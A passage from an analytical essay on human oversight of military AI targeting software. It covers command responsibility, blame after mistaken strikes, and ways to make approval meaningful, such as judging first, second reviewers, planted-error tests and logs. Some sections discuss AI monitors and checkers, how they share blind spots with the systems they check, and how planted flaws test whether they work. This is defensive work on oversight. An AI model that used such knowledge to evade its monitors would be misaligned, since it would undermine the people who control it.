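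It is unclear how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the US company Anduril, is built around one. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents that would help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

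Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and recommends relying less on human judgement where it can't be effective and investing more in testing and technical safeguards. This is close to Santoro's advice, though Davidovic is less confident that designers can settle matters in advance.

### What a commander must know and do

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for her forces' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. These include preventing the crimes, reporting them and punishing those responsible. She must also seek out reasonably available information. The doctrine applies at every level, up to the civilian leaders of the armed forces.

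Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, uses this doctrine to define meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Miller, also a US Army lawyer, wrote in 2021 that a commander must be able to do three things:

1. understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to her forces
2. limit at least when and where it operates
3. investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

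Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks by itself and mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander could use it on roads far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians away. Nearer to towns, she would need to mark places the weapon may not fire at. If it can't tell tanks from civilian vehicles in a town, a person would need to supervise it there, and it would need instructions to stop attacking if it lost contact with that person.

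Miller doesn't require a commander to approve each shot. Commanders have never controlled every shot, and the law holds them responsible for the operation as a whole. This supports exercising judgement in advance, but only within limits of place and time that a commander has chosen knowing the weapon's error rate.

A commander approving the use of the software needs to know how often it is wrong in conditions like those she faces. She may not need to know how it works, just as a pilot needn't know how a guided bomb calculates its course. If she is approving a specific target, she has a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify it. An officer who knows that 10% of a list is wrong and checks only whether the target is male has probably failed in that duty, unless she reasonably relied on someone else's check. Signing her name to the strike doesn't help her, because her legal responsibility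 depends on what she knew and did.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines imperfectly because it covers crimes by people under a commander's authority, and a weapon can't commit a crime. If software misidentifies a bus as a military target and nobody acted with criminal intent or knowledge, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decision to use the software was criminal, which is usually harder.

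Miller accepts that nobody may be liable when a properly tested weapon fails in a way that no one could have foreseen. He argues that this can happen only once, because the commander must then investigate and prevent a repetition. His argument works for a guided bomb with a faulty part, but less well for software that a supplier retrains every month, because each new version can fail in a new way. The argument also depends on units sharing their failure reports. If 50 units used the same software and did not share these reports, each could have one wrongful strike that its commander had no reason to expect.

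Miller's requirement to investigate is also hard to meet if nobody can establish why an AI system acted as it did. In that case, he thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the system's use severely or stop using it.

### Who takes the blame

An officer who approves a strike may receive more blame than her share of the decision warrants. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that phrase for cases where people hold a human responsible even though she had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

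DiNapoli applies the idea to the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's touch-screen system allowed one control station to take over the steering from another without the agreement of anyone there. Control passed to another station by accident, and the confused crew could not correct it in time. The Navy blamed complacency, overconfidence and poor procedure. It charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer responsible for training with dereliction of duty. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the steering system had made such errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system is known to have faced consequences.

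The crew did make mistakes, and a better-trained crew might have avoided the collision. Elish's idea can apply even when the operator is at fault, since its point is that once investigators have found an operator's error, they may stop looking for others.

Blame can also disappear. US inquiries found no negligence by the captain of the Vincennes or by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) argues that responsibility for military AI spreads across designers, operators and policymakers, leaving a gap. The former officials and other sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the Minab strike on the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Those people probably deserve some of the blame, but whoever left the analyst's note about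 the site unconnected to the target database may deserve some too.

The operator may be harmed psychologically as well as punished. *Conscientious Centaurs* suggests that soldiers who work closely with machines may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from taking part in something they believe was wrong. Ramos could at least say that he had weighed the evidence and made the decision. An officer who had 20 seconds and a name on a screen might feel just as guilty, despite having much less reason to.

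Santoro would hold everyone in the chain accountable, but in different degrees. Military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. He would apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known failure, a procurement officer who skipped checks, and a leader who authorised the system. An engineer who followed sound procedures in good faith would bear lighter responsibility.

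DiNapoli's example of a drone ordered to attack a man in a blue hat shows how responsibility for a mistaken strike could be traced to people who acted before it. If the area contained many men in blue hats, the commander and her intelligence staff gave the drone a poor description. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If it could never tell the colours apart and nobody told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible.

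Each of these findings requires records of what the commander ordered, what the drone detected and what its users knew. Santoro is too confident that existing legal frameworks are enough. A civilian engineer at a supplier is generally outside military justice, and a contract may limit the company's liability. A disaster can also result from several small, reasonable decisions, none of which deserves punishment. Chateigner proposes named accountability roles, which could at least stop everyone from blaming someone else. But people will still want to blame somebody when a school is destroyed, and the approving officer will be the easiest person to identify.

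### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Better data would end, or at least narrow, some of these disputes, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do last-minute checks prevent more harm than they cause? | Factual | Tests with planted errors and realistic time limits |
| Can software read an ambiguous street scene as well as a soldier? | Factual | The same footage, shown to both |
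| Do tests predict how an agent with a memory will behave? | Factual | Testing it again after weeks of use |
| How much may an approver rely on other people's assessments? | Legal | Court rulings and states' practice |
| How much worse is a wrongful strike than a missed threat? | Values | Public and political debate |
| Must a person decide on a killing even if software makes fewer mistakes? | Values | Moral argument |
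| Who should answer for a failure that nobody could foresee? | Mostly values | Legislation that assigns the duty |

Different evidence would affect these arguments differently. Suppose careful trials showed that officers wrongly killed ten civilians in every 1,000 strikes and software wrongly killed five. That result would make Santoro's case much stronger and refute Ramos's claim that machines can't do the job, but Villar would still want to know who had assessed each attack.

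DiNapoli's most fundamental reason for human control would also still apply, because he thinks people on one side of a war must be involved to recognise the humanity of those on the other. In this example, keeping human control for that reason would mean five more deaths per 1,000 strikes, which is a lot to accept for a principle. But anyone who rejects his reason has to accept that a machine may kill a person when no human has considered whether that person should die.

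Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would object to the comparison. Schwarz thinks people should ask less about how to make weapons comply with the law and more about whether current choices are leading to a more violent future. That question is partly factual. If software halved the number of wrongful deaths per strike but made targets so easy to find that an army carried out three times as many strikes, total wrongful deaths would rise by 50%.

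## How to make approval a real decision

An officer can judge an AI recommendation only if she has the relevant information, enough time, the competence to assess the evidence and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, her approval may be what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently.

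NATO researchers have tried to turn such conditions into something engineers can build and test. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, which NATO's Science and Technology Organization published in December 2025, presents a research group's findings. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group sees control as a property of a whole system of people, machines and organisations. It offers 17 ways to secure control, from design practices to training, and a "holistic bowtie model" that extends to societies, the Earth and space. That scope is probably too broad to help anyone make an individual decision, such as one about a lorry.

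*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, draws on the same group's work and is more practical. It lists six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. It gives sample requirements for each, such as that the system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and decide. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable. The fictional drone company might write, "Nine out of ten trained officers must identify the vehicle correctly within six minutes of receiving the video." A tester could check that requirement, unlike one that only says "appropriate".

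The Cove offers five draft procedures that an Australian unit could try before new doctrine or equipment arrives. It presents them as examples to adapt and gives no trial results.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The simplest change is to show the commander the drone video and other evidence first, with the software's label and score hidden. She records her own view, such as "40% chance of a launcher", before the screen shows the recommendation. She can then revise her estimate, and the difference between the two entries shows how much weight she gave the advice.

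In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this order on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the other saw the advice first. Half of the advice was misleading. On those items, the group that judged first was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the other group, and copied the bad advice in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8%. When the advice was good, the group that judged first was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest reduction in accuracy from judging first.

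Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people in Spain judge mock criminal cases. Wrong AI advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that designs which made people think for themselves reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. There was also a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked and trusted it, so officers may well resent the extra step.

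None of these participants was choosing a target, and teachers and mock jurors work in very different conditions from a command post. But the results are relevant to the West Point experiment, where every cadet identified the aircraft before receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong advice at a low rate, which may not hold when a screen shows the recommendation first.

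Judging first takes time, and people may stick to a wrong first answer. Another problem is specific to target nomination. The commander is looking at this lorry only because the software picked it, so she can guess the hidden label. The unit could make the label harder to guess by mixing in some vehicles that the software did not flag, but she would then have more videos to watch.

### Showing the evidence, its age and the case against

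Most targeting screens put forward a conclusion for someone to accept or reject. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores an alternative called evaluative AI, which need not recommend anything. The person chooses a hypothesis and the software lists evidence for and against it. If the commander entered "rocket launcher", she might see this:

| Evidence | Source and age | Supports a launcher? |
|---|---|---|
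| A long tube under a tarpaulin | Drone video, 4 minutes old | Yes |
| A radio call about "the delivery" | Intercept, 9 hours old | Weakly |
| Irrigation pipes on the same lorry | Drone video, 2 days old | No |
| Farmhouse listed as a militia store | Database, 7 years old | Weakly, given its age |

The last row is the kind of record that misled reviewers at Minab, and Palantir's later changes to Maven address the same weakness. The design adds reading time and the work of recording where every item came from. *From Evidence to Decision* reviews earlier research in which people who received a recommendation first decided faster, felt more confident and considered the system more practical. A force that chooses software by asking officers which version they like could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

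Two of The Cove's procedures convey similar information by voice. In the "confidence call-and-response", an operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each by name before authorising the strike. The "bias flag" marks a recommendation when the origin of the training data is unknown, when an ally supplied the data, or when someone has recently updated the model. The flag changes the paperwork and can trigger a later review, but it doesn't stop the strike.

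Both are easy to adopt, and the flag would at least alert a commander to an update she had no other way of noticing. The call-and-response could become a ritual, since it is easy to repeat "point nine four" without knowing whether the score means anything in this valley. If the operator also stated the age of the oldest essential evidence, the commander would have something to act on.

War on the Rocks suggests using a second AI as a "live red team" that attacks each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could produce objections faster than any staff officer, but only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of this for computer security:

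**coincident-failure ratio = share of the first system's own errors that the checker misses / share of independently planted errors that it misses**

A ratio of 1 means the checker misses the first system's errors no more often than it misses other errors. If the red team missed 20% of planted errors but 60% of the targeting software's own, the ratio would be 3, and "no objections found" would be weak reassurance. Buying the red team from another company may not solve this, because both suppliers may have trained their models on similar public data.

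### Time for each case, and a second reviewer

A limit on how many cases an officer handles per shift makes "enough time" measurable. If tests show that a competent officer needs 12 minutes to check a nomination, she can handle at most 40 in an eight-hour shift, and fewer with breaks. Targets beyond the limit wait or go to someone else. Under Ghanem's rule, an operator without the necessary time, competence and information should not count as oversight.

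Careful review takes relatively few people, although the usual complaint is that armed forces can't spare them. Checking 1,000 targets for 12 minutes each takes 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Adding 25 or even 50 reviewers would reverse very little of that reduction. Finding qualified reviewers is harder, since they need to be able to do the task unaided. Ghanem would have them practise regularly without the software, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

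The Cove's script for legal officers is a good procedure, but the article's own example leaves too little time for it. The script has five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds. The lawyer in the example has 30 seconds, or six for each question. A lawyer answering honestly would often have to say "I don't know" to the question about independent evidence, and the script is useful only if that answer can stop the strike.

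The Cove also proposes a second approver for strikes above a set threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm or a recommendation from an ally's system. Research on people searching for rare objects gives this only mixed support. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher helped and another in which one did not, and warns that the cost may be prohibitive.

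Adding a second reviewer catches fewer errors than one might expect, partly because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 9%. But suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while half are hard and each misses 50%. Each reviewer still misses 30% on average, but together they now miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. The figure rises further if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved. She should therefore judge without knowing the first answer, and preferably from different evidence, such as a satellite image when her colleague used the drone video. Reserving this second review for targets near homes, schools and clinics would limit the extra work.

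### Planting errors to see who catches them

Even with all of these procedures formally in place, reviewers could still approve nearly everything. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple, with tests of whether oversight works in a particular setting. One such test is to plant false recommendations among the real ones and count how many of the planted ones the reviewers reject.

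Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener at once whether she caught it. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that US airports had reported incomplete results in every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the responsible agency had not analysed the national data it did have. The agency later concluded that the planted images kept screeners alert but were of little use for designing training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) add in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that unrealistic images could make the system less effective.

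Planting may also improve the performance it measures. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. The researchers then added 50 trials with feedback, with a T in half of them for one group and in all of them for the other. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, and that the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting only mislabelled buses may therefore do little to help officers notice a clinic missing from the map.

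#### A worked example

Suppose an officer reviews 200 recommendations, including 20 planted errors, and rejects 6 of the errors. She approves the other 14, which she should have refused, so her catch rate is 30%.

If the software is wrong in 10% of the other 180, they contain 18 real errors. At the same catch rate, she would stop about 5 and approve about 13.

Twenty planted errors are very few, however. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54% for her true catch rate. (An officer who catches half of all errors in the long run would still score six or fewer about 6% of the time.)

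| Her true catch rate | Real errors stopped, out of 18 | Real errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 16 |
| 30% | 5 | 13 |
| 54% | 10 | 8 |

Even the best case in the table is alarming, so the test is informative despite its small size. But it is too small to rank her reliably against a colleague who caught eight. To narrow the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way, the unit would need some 80 planted errors, which means 800 recommendations at the same rate. Pooling several officers' results would reach that number sooner but hide the differences between them.

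In practice nobody may know that the software is wrong 10% of the time, but the test can also help estimate its error rate. If investigators confirm that 6 of the officer's rejections among the 180 caught real errors, and she catches 30% of errors, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which she approved 14. But her catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so the total could be from 11 to 50.

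A catch rate, like an acceptance rate, means little by itself. She was telling right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent if she rejected only 5% of the right ones, but not if she rejected 30% of them.

Finally, the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem's ratio can correct for this if investigators later establish which real errors she missed. She missed 70% of the planted errors, so at a ratio of 1.2 she would miss 84% of the real ones and approve about 15 of the 18.

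#### Where to plant them

Planting a fake target to test officers is more dangerous than planting a fake bomb in an X-ray image, because the target has coordinates that a missile could hit. Ordinary code would have to block every planted case from reaching a weapon, and staff would have to keep planted cases out of databases that other units use. Replaying old cases in exercises is safer, but officers then know someone is testing them and probably try harder.

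*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader version for companies that use AI agents, measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both automatic monitors and people. An armed force could mislabel a school in a copy of its target database, then see whether anyone between the analyst and the commander catches the error. At Minab the error entered long before the final approval, so testing only the last officer would have missed most of the problem.

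Designing these tests takes expertise in running experiments on people. The Pentagon's understaffed responsible-AI division may not be able to do it, because the department is unlikely to fill its vacant posts, according to the audit reported by KJZZ.

### Records and the freedom to refuse

A useful log would record the evidence on the screen, the software version, the commander's first judgement, her final decision and how long she took. Investigators could then work out why a strike went wrong. War on the Rocks cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. The Cove proposes that every AI-derived strike trigger a record of the model, its confidence and the means of verification, and that higher headquarters review these records together.

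Logs could also settle disputes about past practice. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. Time stamps would show whether Kahn and colleagues or Abraham's sources are right.

Keeping records of approvals costs little beyond storage and security, but officers may start writing with a future court in mind and repeat the same careful phrase in every entry. Entries that the system logs automatically are harder to embellish than reasons officers write themselves. Either kind of record is useful only if someone reads it.

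None of this helps an officer who expects trouble for refusing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that when an organisation measures people by throughput, overriding a system should not harm their careers. In a targeting cell, a refusal should count as a completed case, as an approval does. A superior could overrule it, but only by recording a decision in his own name. The officer shouldn't have to prove that the strike would be illegal. War on the Rocks reports that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The Cove reminds its readers that they can say no, and Boardman and McNeish would add a channel for reporting concerns about the system itself.

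Less direct evidence supports this protection than supports judging first, but experience with civilian software suggests that formal permission to disagree is not enough. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. Many of its other ratings may be sound, so the officials were not necessarily wrong to agree so often, but they probably didn't know the 18% figure.

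Freedom to refuse also carries risk. An officer who faces an inquiry for a wrongful strike but no consequence for failing to strike a launcher has a reason to refuse too often, and other soldiers may die as a result. The force should protect refusals made in good faith while still keeping a record of the mistaken ones.

### Speed, and where to spend it

The military objection is that these steps take time, and that delay gets people killed. A rocket launcher can fire while the commander is typing in her estimate. How much the delay matters depends on the target. Suppose that 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, that a ten-minute check catches half of those, and that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat. The check then prevents 5 wrongful strikes, which are as bad as 45 missed threats. If each of the 90 real launchers has a 2% chance per minute of firing or escaping, about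 16 will do so during the check, so the check prevents much more harm than it causes. If the chance is 10% per minute, about 59 will fire or escape, and the check does more harm than good by this measure, though the law still requires whatever precautions are feasible.

A planned strike on a building is easy to check in advance because the building does not move. Staff had several days before the Iran campaign to check fixed sites like the one at Minab, and could have done so without delaying any missile launches.

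Air defence is the opposite case. Boardman and McNeish accept that a weapon protecting a single point may have to react too fast for live supervision, so people must control it beforehand by setting its limits. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's command-and-control centre, Scherrenburg describes missile defences that act by themselves within established parameters, but argues that people should weigh crucial decisions with lethal or strategic consequences.

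Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, make human involvement depend on both autonomy and risk. Their proposal appeared at the US National Defense University but expresses their own views. It sets out five levels, to which the last column adds examples from the fictional valley:

| Level | What the system does | What people must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Interpret and check the output | Flags lorries in the video |
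| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Question its assumptions and logic | Ranks the launchers to strike |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and hold enforced reviews | Moves the drones between roads |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Build ethical limits and accountability into the design | Attacks launchers in the northern zone |
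| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex settings | Test before use and set limits in doctrine | Runs the whole search and attack |

SYNTHComm, the model Annett and Giordano build on this, has mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, transparent outputs and logs that others can audit. They argue that danger comes less from autonomy itself than from weak human engagement, and they rightly expect people to work actively at the lower levels, where Maven and Lavender belong. But they don't say how long a review should last or how to test it, so a unit would have to supply the kind of figures that Boardman and McNeish leave in brackets.

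They would also give high-risk missions deeper human involvement and time-sensitive ones more autonomy. A strike on a launcher about to fire from beside a school is both high-risk and time-sensitive. Neither planned-strike procedures nor air defence rules fit it well, so commanders will have to practise a shortened check, perhaps having someone who hasn't seen the label look at the video once.

Air defence that relies on pre-set rules still needs human review, as the loss of the Tornado showed. The review falls to the people who write the classification criteria, who have months rather than seconds to do it. Ghanem allows machines to act quickly within limits that an accountable person has approved, provided someone can reverse the action soon enough. Shooting down an aircraft can't be reversed, unlike blocking a computer account, so criteria for air defence need harder testing than Ghanem's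 limits for software. That testing should include simulated raids in which testers hide a friendly jet with a dead transponder.
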